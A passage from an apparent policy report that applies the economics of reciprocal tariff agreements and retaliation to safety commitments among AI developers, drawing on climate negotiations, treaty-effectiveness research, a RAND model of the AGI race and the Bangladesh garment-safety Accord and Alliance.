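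The system has not eliminated free-riding. Ludema and Mayda, whose work the 2009 survey describes, found signs of it in the tariffs that emerged from GATT and WTO rounds. Negotiators try to limit free-riding by offering a cut on each product mainly to the country that supplies most of that product.

### The other meaning of "reciprocal"

GATT reciprocity compares *changes* in tariffs by their effect on trade. The "reciprocal tariffs" of Donald Trump's administrations are based on the idea that the United States should match other countries' tariff *levels*, product by product and country by country. Bown, Caliendo and colleagues (2025), in *Reciprocity and the Labor Market Effects of Trade Liberalization*, trace this idea to Wilbur Ross, Trump's first commerce secretary.

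Suppose A's tariffs average 5% and B's average 30%. Under GATT reciprocity, the two can exchange cuts that increase trade equally in both directions and still have very different tariffs afterwards. Under Ross's version, A would raise its tariffs on B's goods to 30% and lower them only as B did. A would also have to charge each partner a different tariff, which would end non-discrimination. (The rates that the US government announced in April 2025 fitted neither definition, since it based most of them on its trade deficit with each country.)

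Even equal percentage cuts would not usually be reciprocal in GATT's sense. Bown and colleagues show that a country with a larger or less open economy needs a smaller tariff change to reciprocate. In their model, China, which joined the WTO in 2001, cut its tariffs by more than reciprocity required, although the United States has since accused it of failing to reciprocate. If China had cut only as much as it needed to, incomes in the United States and elsewhere would have been lower, but fewer workers there would have had to change jobs. China's accession could therefore have hurt American workers even though China more than reciprocated.

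### Ceilings, and what happens when a country breaks one

In trade law, binding a tariff means promising not to raise it above a stated ceiling. The term does not refer to enforcement. A government can charge any tariff up to the ceiling as long as it treats all members alike, and many charge much less than the ceiling. Trade economists call the gap between the ceiling and the applied tariff the binding overhang.

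A ceiling can be better than a fixed tariff because political pressure changes and other governments cannot observe it. The government described earlier would set 9% in calm times and 24% when its producers are pressing it hard. If it is under pressure three-quarters of the time, the best fixed tariff for the two countries together is about 14%, but a ceiling of 20% works better. In calm times the government chooses 9%, which its partner prefers to 14%. Under pressure it charges 20%, which is the best tariff for the two countries together at those times. The countries can't agree on "0% when calm and 20% under pressure" because the government would always claim to be under pressure.

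If a country breaks its ceiling or another WTO rule, its partner must first consult it. If consultation fails, a panel investigates and rules, and either side can appeal. A country that loses is supposed to change its policy, but it may instead offer compensation, such as a lower tariff on something else. The injured country may retaliate only if the two cannot agree on compensation, and only by withdrawing concessions of equivalent value. When the European Union banned beef from cattle treated with hormones, for example, WTO arbitrators estimated how much trade the ban had prevented and used that estimate to limit Canada's retaliation.

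One of GATT's drafters said that its founders had sought "to tame retaliation, to discipline it, to keep it within bounds". Retaliation is rare. GATT authorised it once and the WTO has authorised it in several cases, but the threat of it often leads to a settlement first.

The WTO therefore only partly fits this report's definition of a binding agreement. An outside body judges the breach and limits the penalty, but it has no police and collects no fines, so the injured country has to impose the penalty itself. Retaliation applies only to the future, so a government that breaks the rules keeps what it gained while the case was running. Governments ultimately keep cooperating because the system could otherwise collapse into a tariff war, a threat that needs no outside enforcer.

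In the tariff table, that threat is credible because B loses $450 if it accepts A's tariff but only $200 if it retaliates with its own. A small country cannot make the same threat credibly, because its tariffs do not move world prices. Retaliating would barely hurt the offender and would mostly hurt the small country's own consumers. Developing countries proposed in 1965 that several members should be able to retaliate together on behalf of a small one, and Mexico later suggested letting countries sell their right to retaliate.

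The judicial part of the system has weakened considerably. In December 2019, the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels, no longer had enough members to take a case because the United States had blocked new appointments. Since then, a government that loses before a panel has been able to block the ruling by appealing, because the Appellate Body cannot hear the appeal. In 2020, the European Union, China and several other WTO members agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves.

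Governments can still apply the equivalence rule without judges. When the United States put tariffs on steel and aluminium in 2018, the European Union responded with tariff increases that it described as proportionate. Trump then threatened to tax European cars but did not do it. Staiger argues that the restrained response was the system working as intended, although he concedes that the wider American trade actions of those years may amount to a one-sided trade war.

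### When imports surge

A country gains more from cost-shifting when it imports more, so a sudden rise in imports makes cheating more tempting. Bagwell and Staiger analysed this in *A Theory of Managed Trade* (1990), using reasoning similar to Rotemberg and Saloner's on cartels in a boom.

Suppose A and B have a discount factor of 0.6 and have agreed on free trade. If A cheats, it gains $250 now and loses $200 in every later period. Those losses total $300 in today's value, so A keeps to the agreement. Then bicycle imports double for one period. Cheating would now bring A $500, which is more than the $300 it would lose, so free trade breaks down.

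The countries can save the agreement by letting A charge a temporary tariff of $5 during the surge. Raising the tariff from $5 to $20 would then gain A only about $281, less than the $300 it would lose. B is worse off for a while, but a tariff war would cost it more.

GATT's escape clauses allow a government to suspend an obligation under certain conditions, but its partners can then claim compensation or withdraw equivalent concessions. Governments are also more willing to accept a low tariff ceiling if they know they can suspend it. In their later survey, Bagwell and Staiger interpret much of the limited retaliation that occurs as this kind of adjustment to shocks, while the full tariff war remains a threat.

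### Do governments really behave this way?

The economist Paul Krugman and others have doubted that influence over world prices matters much to real trade policy. Ministers hardly ever mention the terms of trade. Bagwell and Staiger reply that ministers talk about "market access" instead, which is much the same thing, because a tariff that lowers a foreign seller's price also reduces how much that seller exports.

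The best evidence for the theory comes from Broda, Limão and Weinstein (2008), whose results Bagwell and Staiger report. They studied 15 countries that set their own tariffs before joining the WTO. On average, tariffs were 9 percentage points higher on goods whose world prices the country strongly influenced than on goods whose prices it influenced little. That gap is roughly as large as these countries' average tariff. Influence on world prices also explained more of the variation in tariffs between industries than the usual measures of political influence did.

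American data fit the theory too. US trade barriers never negotiated under GATT were higher where the country had more market power, but its negotiated tariffs showed no such pattern. A study of 16 countries that joined the WTO after 1995 found that their tariff cuts matched the theory's predictions. Other research found that American and European cuts in the last GATT round were larger on products from countries that had made larger cuts themselves.

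More recent evidence is less favourable. Staiger acknowledges that several studies of Trump's first-term tariffs cast doubt on the claim that foreigners paid much of them, at least in the short run. A tariff shifts cost abroad only if foreign sellers lower their prices. One would expect them to do so for the United States more than for any other country, because it buys so much, but prices may take several years to adjust.

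### Tying the government's own hands

In a rival account, governments sign trade agreements to protect themselves from their own lobbies. Maggi and Rodríguez-Clare (1998) ruled out any cost-shifting motive by modelling a country too small to influence world prices.

The problem arises because investors choose which industry to put their money into before that industry lobbies for a tariff. Suppose that, once the investments are made, a steel tariff would cost the economy 5, and the steelmakers offer the government 6 in political support. The government accepts. But investors expected this and had already put too much money into steel, which cost the economy another 3. The steelmakers don't compensate the government for that loss, because it has already happened by the time they bargain. Overall, the government is 2 worse off than if it could never have granted the tariff. An international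 agreement that rules out the tariff solves the problem, and lets the government tell the steelmakers that it can't grant one.

In a later paper (2007), Maggi and Rodríguez-Clare combined this motive with cost-shifting. Their model predicts larger tariff cuts where capital can easily move between industries. If a tariff would soon attract new competitors, it isn't worth much to the existing firms, so they resist the agreement less. The model also helps explain why governments agree on ceilings rather than exact tariffs.

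Bagwell and Staiger accept that there is some evidence for this motive but argue that it explains few of the WTO's main features. A government that wants help resisting lobbying by its steelmakers gains from giving up its own tariff even if no other country cuts its tariffs, so it has no obvious reason to insist on an even exchange. The two accounts may apply to different countries, with large ones seeking lower foreign tariffs and small ones seeking a reason to refuse their own lobbies.

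### Countries that cut first

Some economists think a unilateral cut can also lead another country to cut its tariffs, by changing that country's politics. In the model of Krishna and Mitra (2005), this happens through the partner's exporters. When A cuts its tariff on B's tractors, B's tractor makers have more to gain from expanding, but B's own tariffs hold them back by keeping workers and capital in the industries that compete with imports. Suppose organising a lobby costs the tractor makers 10, and free trade at home was worth 8 to them before A's cut and 12 after it. The cut makes the lobby worthwhile, and B's government then hears from exporters who want lower tariffs as well as from bicycle makers who want higher ones.

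Opponents at home can block a trade agreement after governments have negotiated it. Coates and Ludema (2001) argue that a large country can make this less likely in its partner country by lowering its own tariff in advance. The early cut reduces what is at stake in the partner's political battle, so opponents there fight less hard. The large country gives up some bargaining power in return for this lower risk, which makes the early cut a kind of insurance.

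Both mechanisms depend on people within B disagreeing about trade. In Hoel's model of emissions, each country acts as a single decision-maker, and one country's early cut mostly gives the others a reason to do less. Here, A's tariff cut strengthens one group in B or weakens another, so B's government may change its policy even though B as a whole has no new reason to reciprocate.

Much liberalisation has been unilateral. The World Bank estimated in *Global Economic Prospects 2005* that developing countries' own reforms accounted for about two-thirds of the fall in their average tariffs between 1983 and 2003. The last GATT round accounted for about a quarter, and regional agreements for most of the rest. The large industrial countries, by contrast, did most of the bargaining in GATT.

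This division only partly fits the cost-shifting theory. Small countries should have little to bargain with, and should be able to cut their own tariffs without worsening the world prices they face. But Broda and his co-authors found that even apparently small countries can influence the prices of many of their imports, so under the theory they should have held out for something in return, and many did not. Some governments had come to believe that protection was holding their economies back, and some cut tariffs as a condition of loans from the World Bank or the International Monetary Fund. The estimate counts the cuts tied to loans as unilateral because no trading partner made a matching cut, although the governments did get the loans in exchange.

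## Does trade reciprocity carry over to safety?

Governments exchange tariff cuts because each cut gives a trading partner something it wants and can lose again. Rival firms might exchange safety measures in the same way, but the trade theory relies on six features of tariffs that safety may lack:

- A tariff harms foreigners through a price.
- A government can withdraw a concession from one partner and leave the others alone.
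- Retaliation can match the offence, and governments can reverse it.
- Governments publish their tariffs.
- Negotiators can measure concessions in a common unit, the value of trade.
- Governments expect to keep dealing with each other.

### Three effects of carelessness

The payoffs in the running example might come from three effects of carelessness. This breakdown is the report's own illustration, not an estimate for any industry. Suppose carelessness saves a firm k, the cost of care. It also moves m from a careful rival to the careless firm, because some customers prefer a cheaper or earlier product. Finally, it costs each firm h in expected accident losses, perhaps because one firm's accident puts buyers off the whole industry.

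| | B careful | B careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 10, 10 | 10 − m − h, 10 + k + m − h |
| **A careless** | 10 + k + m − h, 10 − m − h | 10 + k − 2h, 10 + k − 2h |

If k is 2, m is 4 and h is 3, a careless firm with a careful rival earns 13, and the rival earns 3. If both firms are careless, they earn 6 each, because neither takes customers from the other and each pays for both firms' accidents. These are the payoffs of the original prisoner's dilemma.

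Whatever its rival does, a firm gains k + m − h by being careless. The two firms together prefer care if 2h is more than k. With k and m fixed at 2 and 4, the outcome depends on h:

| Accident cost, h | Each firm's profit if both are careless | Gain from being careless | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** (below k/2) | 11 | 5.5 | The firms want no agreement |
| **3** (between k/2 and k + m) | 6 | 3 | Threatened retaliation is credible and can sustain care |
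| **7** (above k + m) | −2 | −1 | Care pays anyway, and the threat is empty |

The trade model applies only to the middle range, where a firm whose rival is careless does better by being careless too, so its threat to retaliate is credible. The lowest discount factor that sustains care is (k + m − h) / (m + h), which is 0.82 when h is 1.5, the familiar 3/7 when h is 3, and 0.11 when h is 5. Retaliation therefore deters carelessness best when accidents are almost costly enough to deter it on their own.

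### Harm that no price carries

In the tariff example, the $5 per bicycle that B's sellers lost went to A's treasury, and with matching tariffs, the two transfers cancelled out. The m in the illustration likewise moves profit between firms and cancels out if both are careless.

In the theory, governments need no further correction once a trade agreement has removed the cost-shifting, because each bears the remaining effects of its own tariff. A careless firm, however, bears only part of the remaining harm, and the rest falls on the other firm. Suppose an agreement fixed market shares, so that m was zero, and h was 1.5. A firm would save 2 by being careless and lose 1.5, so it would still be careless, even though the two firms together would lose 3. An agreement modelled on GATT could therefore work as intended and still produce too little care.

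Reciprocity between the firms would also leave out harm to the public. Suppose each careless firm causes expected harm of 5 per period to bystanders. Neither firm pays for this harm, so the three ranges do not change. If h is 0.5, both firms are content to be careless and earn 11 each, while the public loses 10. Reciprocity cannot reduce this harm, because neither firm wants to change the outcome.

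In the middle range, the threat of retaliation protects the public only as long as nobody carries it out. If B responds to A's carelessness with its own, the harm to bystanders doubles from 5 to 10. Mistakes make this worse. In the earlier example with unreliable alarms, two firms that kept their promise still spent about three periods in every thirteen punishing each other, so bystanders would lose an average of 2.3 per period. Retaliatory tariffs also hurt bystanders, mainly the retaliating country's own consumers, but its government at least has to answer to them.

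### Care cannot be withheld from one rival

When Canada retaliated over hormone-treated beef, it could raise tariffs only on European goods. A firm can't single out one rival by cutting its safety testing, because that testing protects all its rivals from the fallout of an accident, whether or not they test their own products. If firm A is careless and firm B responds by being careless too, a third firm, C, loses another 3 in expected accidents even though it kept its commitment.

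Climate policy has the same difficulty. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, point out that countries that cut emissions cannot exclude others from the benefits. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* compares how other treaties deal with this. WTO members exchange concessions, so each has a reason to bring a claim when another breaks a commitment. Human rights treaties involve no such exchange and rely on reporting, monitoring and individual complaints. Disarmament treaties use independent inspectors, because every state has an interest in every other state's compliance. Safety among rival firms seems most like disarmament, which suggests that inspection would sustain it better than retaliation.

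Retaliation is also harder to reverse in safety than in trade. A government can lift a tariff next month and trade will mostly recover. A firm that retaliates by stopping safety tests can resume them, but it cannot undo an accident that happened in the meantime. An AI developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) cannot take back the copies.

### Care is hard to see and harder to measure

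A promise to take care over safety is harder to sustain than a tariff agreement because violations are harder to detect. A firm may find out late, or never, that its rival skipped a test, while an exporter learns of a higher tariff as soon as it is charged at the border.

Even if firm B noticed that firm A had skipped tests, it would struggle to respond in proportion. WTO arbitrators can estimate how much trade a measure has prevented, but there is no agreed way to work out how many tests B would have to skip to balance those A skipped.

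The computation used to train a model is the nearest thing AI has to a common unit. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that most of the treaty proposals they reviewed regulate models above some threshold of training computation. The chips used for training are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so governments can count them and withhold them from a particular buyer. But the proposed thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000, and any threshold needs regular revision because better algorithms achieve more with the same computation.

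Computation also gives a rough measure of how capable a model will be. Two developers could use it to exchange equal cuts in computation, but it doesn't measure how carefully they check their models, so they couldn't use it to exchange equal increases in care. Tests of the finished model come closer to measuring safety, though small changes in a test's wording can change the result considerably. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that such tests could not yet certify a system as safe. They also report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that cannot answer hard biology questions probably can't help anyone build a biological weapon, but a model that can answer them may not be much help either. Rivals could therefore agree to run the same tests and check that they had done so, but showing that their models were equally safe would be much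 harder.

### Accidents that end the game

GATT members expected to trade with each other indefinitely, but two AI developers may not expect to keep competing indefinitely, because one could gain a lasting lead or an accident could shut down the industry.

Suppose each careless firm adds a 5% chance per period of an accident that ends the business for both firms, on top of the accidents already counted in h. With a discount factor of 0.9, a future of mutual care is worth 90 today, so a careless firm expects to lose another 4.5. That is more than the 3 it gains by being careless, so the firm is careful without any threat.

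But the two firms may disagree about the danger. If A thinks the chance is only 1%, it expects to lose only 0.9 by being careless, so it is careless. B, which still believes the chance is 5%, could punish A by being careless for one period before both returned to care. But B would gain 3 and add an expected loss of about 4.3, so it would rather stay careful. A can therefore take advantage of B because B is more worried. B could instead threaten to be careless forever, which is more credible because B has less of a future to lose if the industry is permanently careless. But A may expect B to relent, since both would be better off returning to care.

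Among AI developers, the firm most convinced of the danger has the least believable threat to race. A small country's threat to retaliate in trade is also hard to believe, because retaliation hurts it more than it hurts the offender.

### What rivals could exchange instead

Firms could exchange something that behaves more like a tariff cut than care does. Some candidates do better than others:

| What firms exchange | Can a firm withhold it from one rival? | Can the rival see it? | Is there a common unit? | What happens if it stops? |
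|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Care in testing** | No | Barely | No | The public faces more danger |
| **Threat information and access to tests** | Yes | It sees what arrives, but not what the sender keeps back | Only roughly | The rival is less well protected, and so may its users be |
| **Delays between releases** | No | Yes | Weeks | The race speeds up |
| **Access to a market** | Yes, if a government controls it | Yes | Money | The firm loses sales and customers lose choice |

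Reciprocity seems promising for sharing threat information, because a company can tell a rival about a new way of attacking AI models and stop sharing if the rival never shares anything in return. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends that the two governments share information about emerging threats and ways of testing for dangerous capabilities. He does not want this to be a strict exchange, because he thinks that binding reciprocal agreements are probably out of reach for now and that each country should act on safety for its own reasons. He argues that if a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it.

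That example also shows why information can be weak leverage. If A benefits when B uses a safety technique, A has little reason to withhold it, and B knows this. The threat to stop sharing works better for things that mainly help the recipient, such as use of a rival's testing equipment.

A firm can still use such an exchange to support a promise of care, which economists call issue linkage. Suppose A and B have a discount factor of 0.3. A firm that cheats on care gains 3 at once and loses 4 in every later period, a loss worth only 1.7 today, so a promise of care can't hold by itself. But the firms also share threat reports. Each spends 1 per period writing them and receives information worth 9. If any breach ends both arrangements, a firm that neglects care and stops writing reports gains 4 at once but loses 12 in every later period, a loss worth 5.1 today. Both promises hold because this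 loss exceeds the gain.

Linking the two promises can make both fail. If the reports are worth only 5 instead of 9, the cheat's later losses are worth 3.4, less than the 4 it gains, so it breaks both promises. The sharing of reports would have survived alone. Firms should therefore link care to an exchange with plenty of value to spare.

Sheehan opposes one prominent form of linkage, in which China would do more on safety in return for looser US controls on chip exports. He argues that real progress requires a sustained desire to solve the problem, which a half-hearted concession won't provide. His argument is persuasive for the parts of safety that outsiders can't observe, but less so for a specific test that an inspector can watch.

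Matched limits on speed are easier to check. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that developers agree on a minimum gap between major releases. The gap would start small, grow by perhaps two weeks after each release and stop at a ceiling of, say, 12 or 24 weeks. Developers would spend the extra time on safety tests, and they could shorten the gap again if one of them broke the agreement. If everyone slowed down equally, no developer would fall behind the others, much as reciprocal tariff cuts leave world prices unchanged.

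Starting with a short limit reduces the risk, since a firm whose rivals never follow has lost only two weeks. But the temptation to defect grows as the limit gets longer. Under a 24-week limit, a defector could gain more than five months, which may be longer than the lead that separates the top American companies. The same limit would also affect firms unequally. A 12-week minimum between releases would greatly slow a firm that releases a new model every month but wouldn't affect one that releases every quarter. A release date is also weak evidence of what a company does internally, since it can keep training a model and using it for its own research before release.

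Denying market access is the safety penalty most like a tariff. A government that closes its market to a careless firm's products penalises only that firm, the penalty can be measured in money, and no one has to lower their own safety standards to impose it. But firms can sometimes avoid trade barriers. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026), a student essay, notes that China's share of American direct imports fell by eight percentage points between 2017 and 2024, while total imports kept rising because firms bought from Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan instead. It argues that AI developers would find evasion harder because only about two dozen organisations work at the frontier, but acknowledges that the spread of models anyone can download is eroding this advantage.

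### What climate negotiators learned

Climate negotiators have worked on a similar problem for decades, and researchers have tested some of their solutions. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and the others review its progress. Shortly before the agreement, MacKay, Cramton and colleagues (2015) argued in *How to design climate negotiations* that individual commitments and reviews would not overcome free-riding. They wanted countries to make a common commitment, "I will if you will", to charge the same carbon price.

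In the earlier example of 20 countries, a country that pledges to cut its pollution alone loses 6. But if the countries are negotiating one rule for all, a country that supports a cut is supporting a cut by all 20, which gains it 70. A selfish government that would pledge nothing alone therefore argues for an ambitious rule.

Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft add in *An International Carbon-Price Commitment Promotes Cooperation* that a single price is an obvious thing for countries to agree on, and that each country could choose how to implement it. Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt (2022) simulated climate talks in *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, using Model UN groups, whose members role-play as diplomats. Their results support the idea that a uniform commitment leads to more ambitious action than individual ones.

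A common rule determines how much each country must cut, but does not ensure that the country complies. Once the other 19 have made their cuts, the last country still gains 6 by not making its own. AI developers could use a common rule to agree on a release gap or a set of tests, but each would still gain by not complying once the others had.

### Pledge and review in the laboratory

The Paris approach relies on reviews to make countries keep their pledges. Barrett and Dannenberg tested how effective reviews are, with 195 students in groups of five. Each student received 5 black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, which they could keep or contribute. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, a "catastrophe" cost each member €20. Each chip beyond 50 reduced the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points,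 until it reached zero at 100.

Beyond 50, a student who contributed a red chip gave up €1 and got back about €0.45, which is €0.05 plus 2% of €20. The group got back €2.25 in total. Each student therefore did best by contributing nothing, even though the group did best if everyone contributed everything.

The students chose a group target, then pledged individual amounts, then contributed in two stages. Everyone could see what the others had done. In some groups, students also graded each other on the German school scale from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

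In every version, pledges fell short of the target and contributions fell short of the pledges. Reviews mainly raised targets and pledges. A review before or halfway through the contributions made no statistically significant difference to how much students gave. A review at the end had the largest effect, presumably because students knew it was coming. It raised average contributions by 19% and reduced the risk of catastrophe from 84% to 62%, but even this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.112).

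Students who pledged little almost always contributed little, but those who pledged a lot did not always contribute a lot. One or two free-riders could also make a group fail, because other students saw their low contributions and gave less in the second stage. The 11 most successful groups averaged 0.09 students who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage, compared with 1.66 in the six unsuccessful groups.

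Five students playing a single game are a poor model of 200 governments, and the students had no voters, customers or investors to impress. But they could compare contributions exactly, whereas countries expressed their Paris pledges in several ways, including total emissions, emissions relative to the size of the economy, and emissions relative to a forecast. AI developers' safety pledges are at least as hard to compare. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that reviews did harm, and concluded that countries should keep them but add something stronger.

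### Climate clubs

One stronger option is the climate club, which the economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2015. Members charge an agreed minimum price for carbon and put a tariff on goods from countries outside the club. This is another example of issue linkage. Members can't exclude other countries from the benefits of a stable climate, so they restrict access to their markets instead.

In the example of 20 countries, joining costs a country 6. Suppose each member's tariff costs an outsider 0.5. With three members, outsiders lose only 1.5 and stay out, but with 13 they lose 6.5 and do better to join. The club therefore has two stable outcomes, one in which nearly everyone joins and one in which it never forms. To reach the first, it needs enough founders, or a few with very large markets.

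A climate club's tariff on outsiders is an unusually credible penalty, because a large country can gain from a moderate tariff and so loses nothing by imposing it. A country that retaliated by polluting more would damage its own climate. But outsiders may respond with their own tariffs, which could start the kind of trade war that GATT was meant to prevent.

A safety club for AI would work similarly if governments with large markets admitted only models that had passed certain tests. It would punish careless developers without making other developers less careful, and it could also affect firms that had not signed any agreement.

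### Which treaties have worked?

Some broader evidence suggests that trade agreements succeed where other agreements struggle. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the quantitative research on treaties. According to the lead researcher's account for Democracy Without Borders, the team went through 24,096 records and found 224 evaluations.

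Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, report no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Among these treaties, the only feature that seemed to help was an enforcement mechanism, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Provisions for complaints, oversight or transparency were not associated with better results.

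This pattern fits the trade theory, since tariff concessions are the easiest to exchange and withdraw, but it doesn't establish the theory. Governments may comply with trade agreements because they wanted more trade anyway, and imports are easier to measure than torture or the risk of war. Governments also choose which treaties to give strong enforcement, and they may choose the ones they already expect to keep.

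The review has other limits. It combines studies of very different outcomes by converting their results to a statistical scale that mixes an effect's size with how clearly it stands out from chance. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties may not have been studied rigorously enough to show a benefit, and they call for better evidence. The average across treaties can also hide individual successes, such as the Montreal Protocol.

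The finding on transparency suggests that publishing information achieves little alone. This is discouraging for voluntary AI commitments, which often consist largely of transparency. An enforcer still needs the published information, however, to know whom to punish.

### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Reciprocal threats are useful only if rivals are tempted to break their word. The RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) examines when rivals in AI face this temptation. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thought in most or all tasks of economic or military importance.

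In their model, two countries, such as the United States and China, each choose between an ordinary pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them develops AGI. The winner receives W and the other L. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Both pay a cost c if either accelerates, because AGI is then more dangerous. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

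(0.5 − x)(W − L) > c

Suppose W is 100, L is 20 and x is 0.3. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 50% to 70%, which is worth 0.2 × 80, or 16.

| | Expected payoffs if c is 10 | Expected payoffs if c is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both keep the ordinary pace** | 60 each | 60 each |
| **Only one accelerates** | 66 for it, 34 for the other | 56 for it, 24 for the other |
| **Both accelerate** | 50 each | 40 each |

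Despite its title, the RAND study does not claim that the race must be a prisoner's dilemma. Each country accelerates regardless of what the other does when the cost is 10, but the game is a stag hunt when the cost is 20.

In 2026 some critics argued that the race between countries to build a dangerous system is not a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that stopping is worth 0 if both countries stop, that winning is worth W, and that whoever builds the system has a probability π of causing a catastrophe that harms everyone by D. If its rival has stopped, a country does better by building only when (1 − π)W is greater than πD, which means π is less than W / (W + D). If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a country should stop once π exceeds 10%, provided the other stops too. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

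This condition does not include the payoff from losing the race, because a country cannot lose to a rival that has really stopped. But the fear of a rival's victory, probably the most common argument for racing, does affect how much trust a country needs before it stops. Suppose π is 20%, winning is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −9. If losing is worth −1, a country should stop when it is at least 44% sure that its rival will. If losing is worth −3, it needs to be 62% sure.

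The RAND researchers and the critics therefore disagree less about the structure of the race than about the size of its risks and rewards, and the estimates that matter are those of the decision-makers. A leader who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1%, or who expects the technology to save his own life, may still face a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risks and rewards in the same way, and they list this among the model's limitations.

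Both arguments also assume that a second reckless developer adds no danger. The RAND cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country whose rival has accelerated has nothing more to lose by accelerating too. In the illustration with k, m and h, each careless firm adds its own h. If the second country to accelerate likewise added another c, the stag hunt would disappear. Both countries would accelerate if c were below 16, and neither would if it were above. Assuming a fixed c is reasonable if only the first system to arrive matters, but less so if the main danger is a series of separate accidents or attacks.

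Abraham and colleagues also consider a repeated version, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries can punish an earlier breach. Suppose that accelerating earns nothing extra before AGI arrives. Under the grim trigger, their condition for cooperation then becomes

c > (chance that AGI arrives in a given round) × (0.5 − x)(W − L)

With c at 10 and the other numbers as before, cooperation can last as long as that chance is below 62.5%. This limit is less generous than it sounds, because a round has to be long enough for a country to notice that its rival has accelerated and to respond. If that takes two years and AGI might well arrive in that time, the threat of a response comes too late to deter the rival. Cooperation is also harder if faster development brings large profits before AGI arrives.

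Verification helps sustain cooperation in both games. It is enough by itself in the stag hunt, but in the prisoner's dilemma it works only if each country can detect cheating in time to punish it.

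## What happened when other industries tried both kinds of commitment?

The clothing industry offers the closest comparison between binding and non-binding commitments. In April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Foreign brands then set up two safety schemes in Bangladesh. One was a contract with trade unions that the unions could enforce. The other was an association of brands whose members gave up the right to sue each other.

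These brands face roughly the same choice as in the running example. A careful brand makes its suppliers install fire doors and strengthen weak columns, so it probably pays more for its shirts, while a careless brand buys from whichever factory is cheapest. Many brands already paid for safety audits, but the audits had little effect. Auditors had visited the Tazreen factory only a few weeks before a fire there killed at least 117 people in November 2012 (Ahlquist and Mosley, 2021, *Firm Participation in Voluntary Regulatory Initiatives*).

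Unions and campaigners had drafted a binding agreement before the Tazreen factory fire. PVH, which owns Tommy Hilfiger, and the German retailer Tchibo signed it in 2012, but it would take effect only once four brands had signed. Gap helped write the text but then decided to rely on its own monitoring, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour groups that took part in the talks. The agreement was still two signatures short when the fire happened, so it had not made any factory safer, even though both signatories had kept their conditional pledge. After the Rana Plaza collapse, 40 brands signed a version that did not require a minimum number of signatories.

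### Two contracts

That version was the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), which ran for five years. The rival scheme rested on the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety's *Members Agreement*, also for five years. Their main terms were these:

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| **Parties** | Brands and trade unions | Brands only |
| **Members** | 220 brands by 2015, many of them European | Fewer than 30, mostly North American |
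| **Inspectors** | Work under a chief inspector independent of brands, unions and factories | Each brand picks from an approved list |
| **Repairs** | Brand must make the factory carry them out on a fixed schedule | Brand directs a repair plan with "reasonable timelines" |
| **Unsafe factories** | Brand must warn a factory that won't cooperate, then stop buying from it | Brand stops buying from factories that it has itself judged unsafe |
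| **Paying for repairs** | Brand must agree terms that make them affordable | Brands may offer loans |
| **Largest annual fee** | $500,000 | $1 million |
| **Enforcement** | Committee ruling, then binding arbitration | The association's internal procedures |

The Alliance was stricter in some respects. It promised to inspect every factory its members used within a year, while the Accord allowed two years and required only a limited first inspection at factories that accounted for up to 35% of a brand's orders. But the Accord protected workers who refused to enter a building they reasonably thought unsafe. The Alliance added a narrower protection, for imminent and serious danger to life, in *Members Agreement Amendment 1* (2014).

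The committee that ran the Accord had three union representatives, three brand representatives, and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency. It had 21 days to decide a dispute by majority vote. Either side could then appeal to arbitrators, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce their award.

### How far did the Alliance bind its members?

The Alliance's agreement was a contract under New York law that bound members to pay their fees. One of the largest buyers, paying $1 million a year with two years' fees due at the start, would have owed another $3 million if it had left after six months. After two years, the cost of leaving fell to one year's fee. A brand that stopped buying from Bangladesh paid no exit fee but still owed at least its first two years' fees.

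The safety duties were much weaker. Members waived all claims against each other and stated that the agreement gave no rights to workers or other third parties. Only the association could deal with a breach, through its own procedures. Even with the exit fee, a brand that paid its fees and neglected its factories faced no penalty from a court or arbitrator. By this report's definition, only the commitment to pay was binding.

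Rival brands would probably have been unreliable enforcers, since a brand that accuses a competitor invites accusations in return. The Accord gave unions, which had no factories of their own to defend, the right to bring a case. This addressed the need for somebody who wants to impose penalties, which the theory of penalties tends to take for granted.

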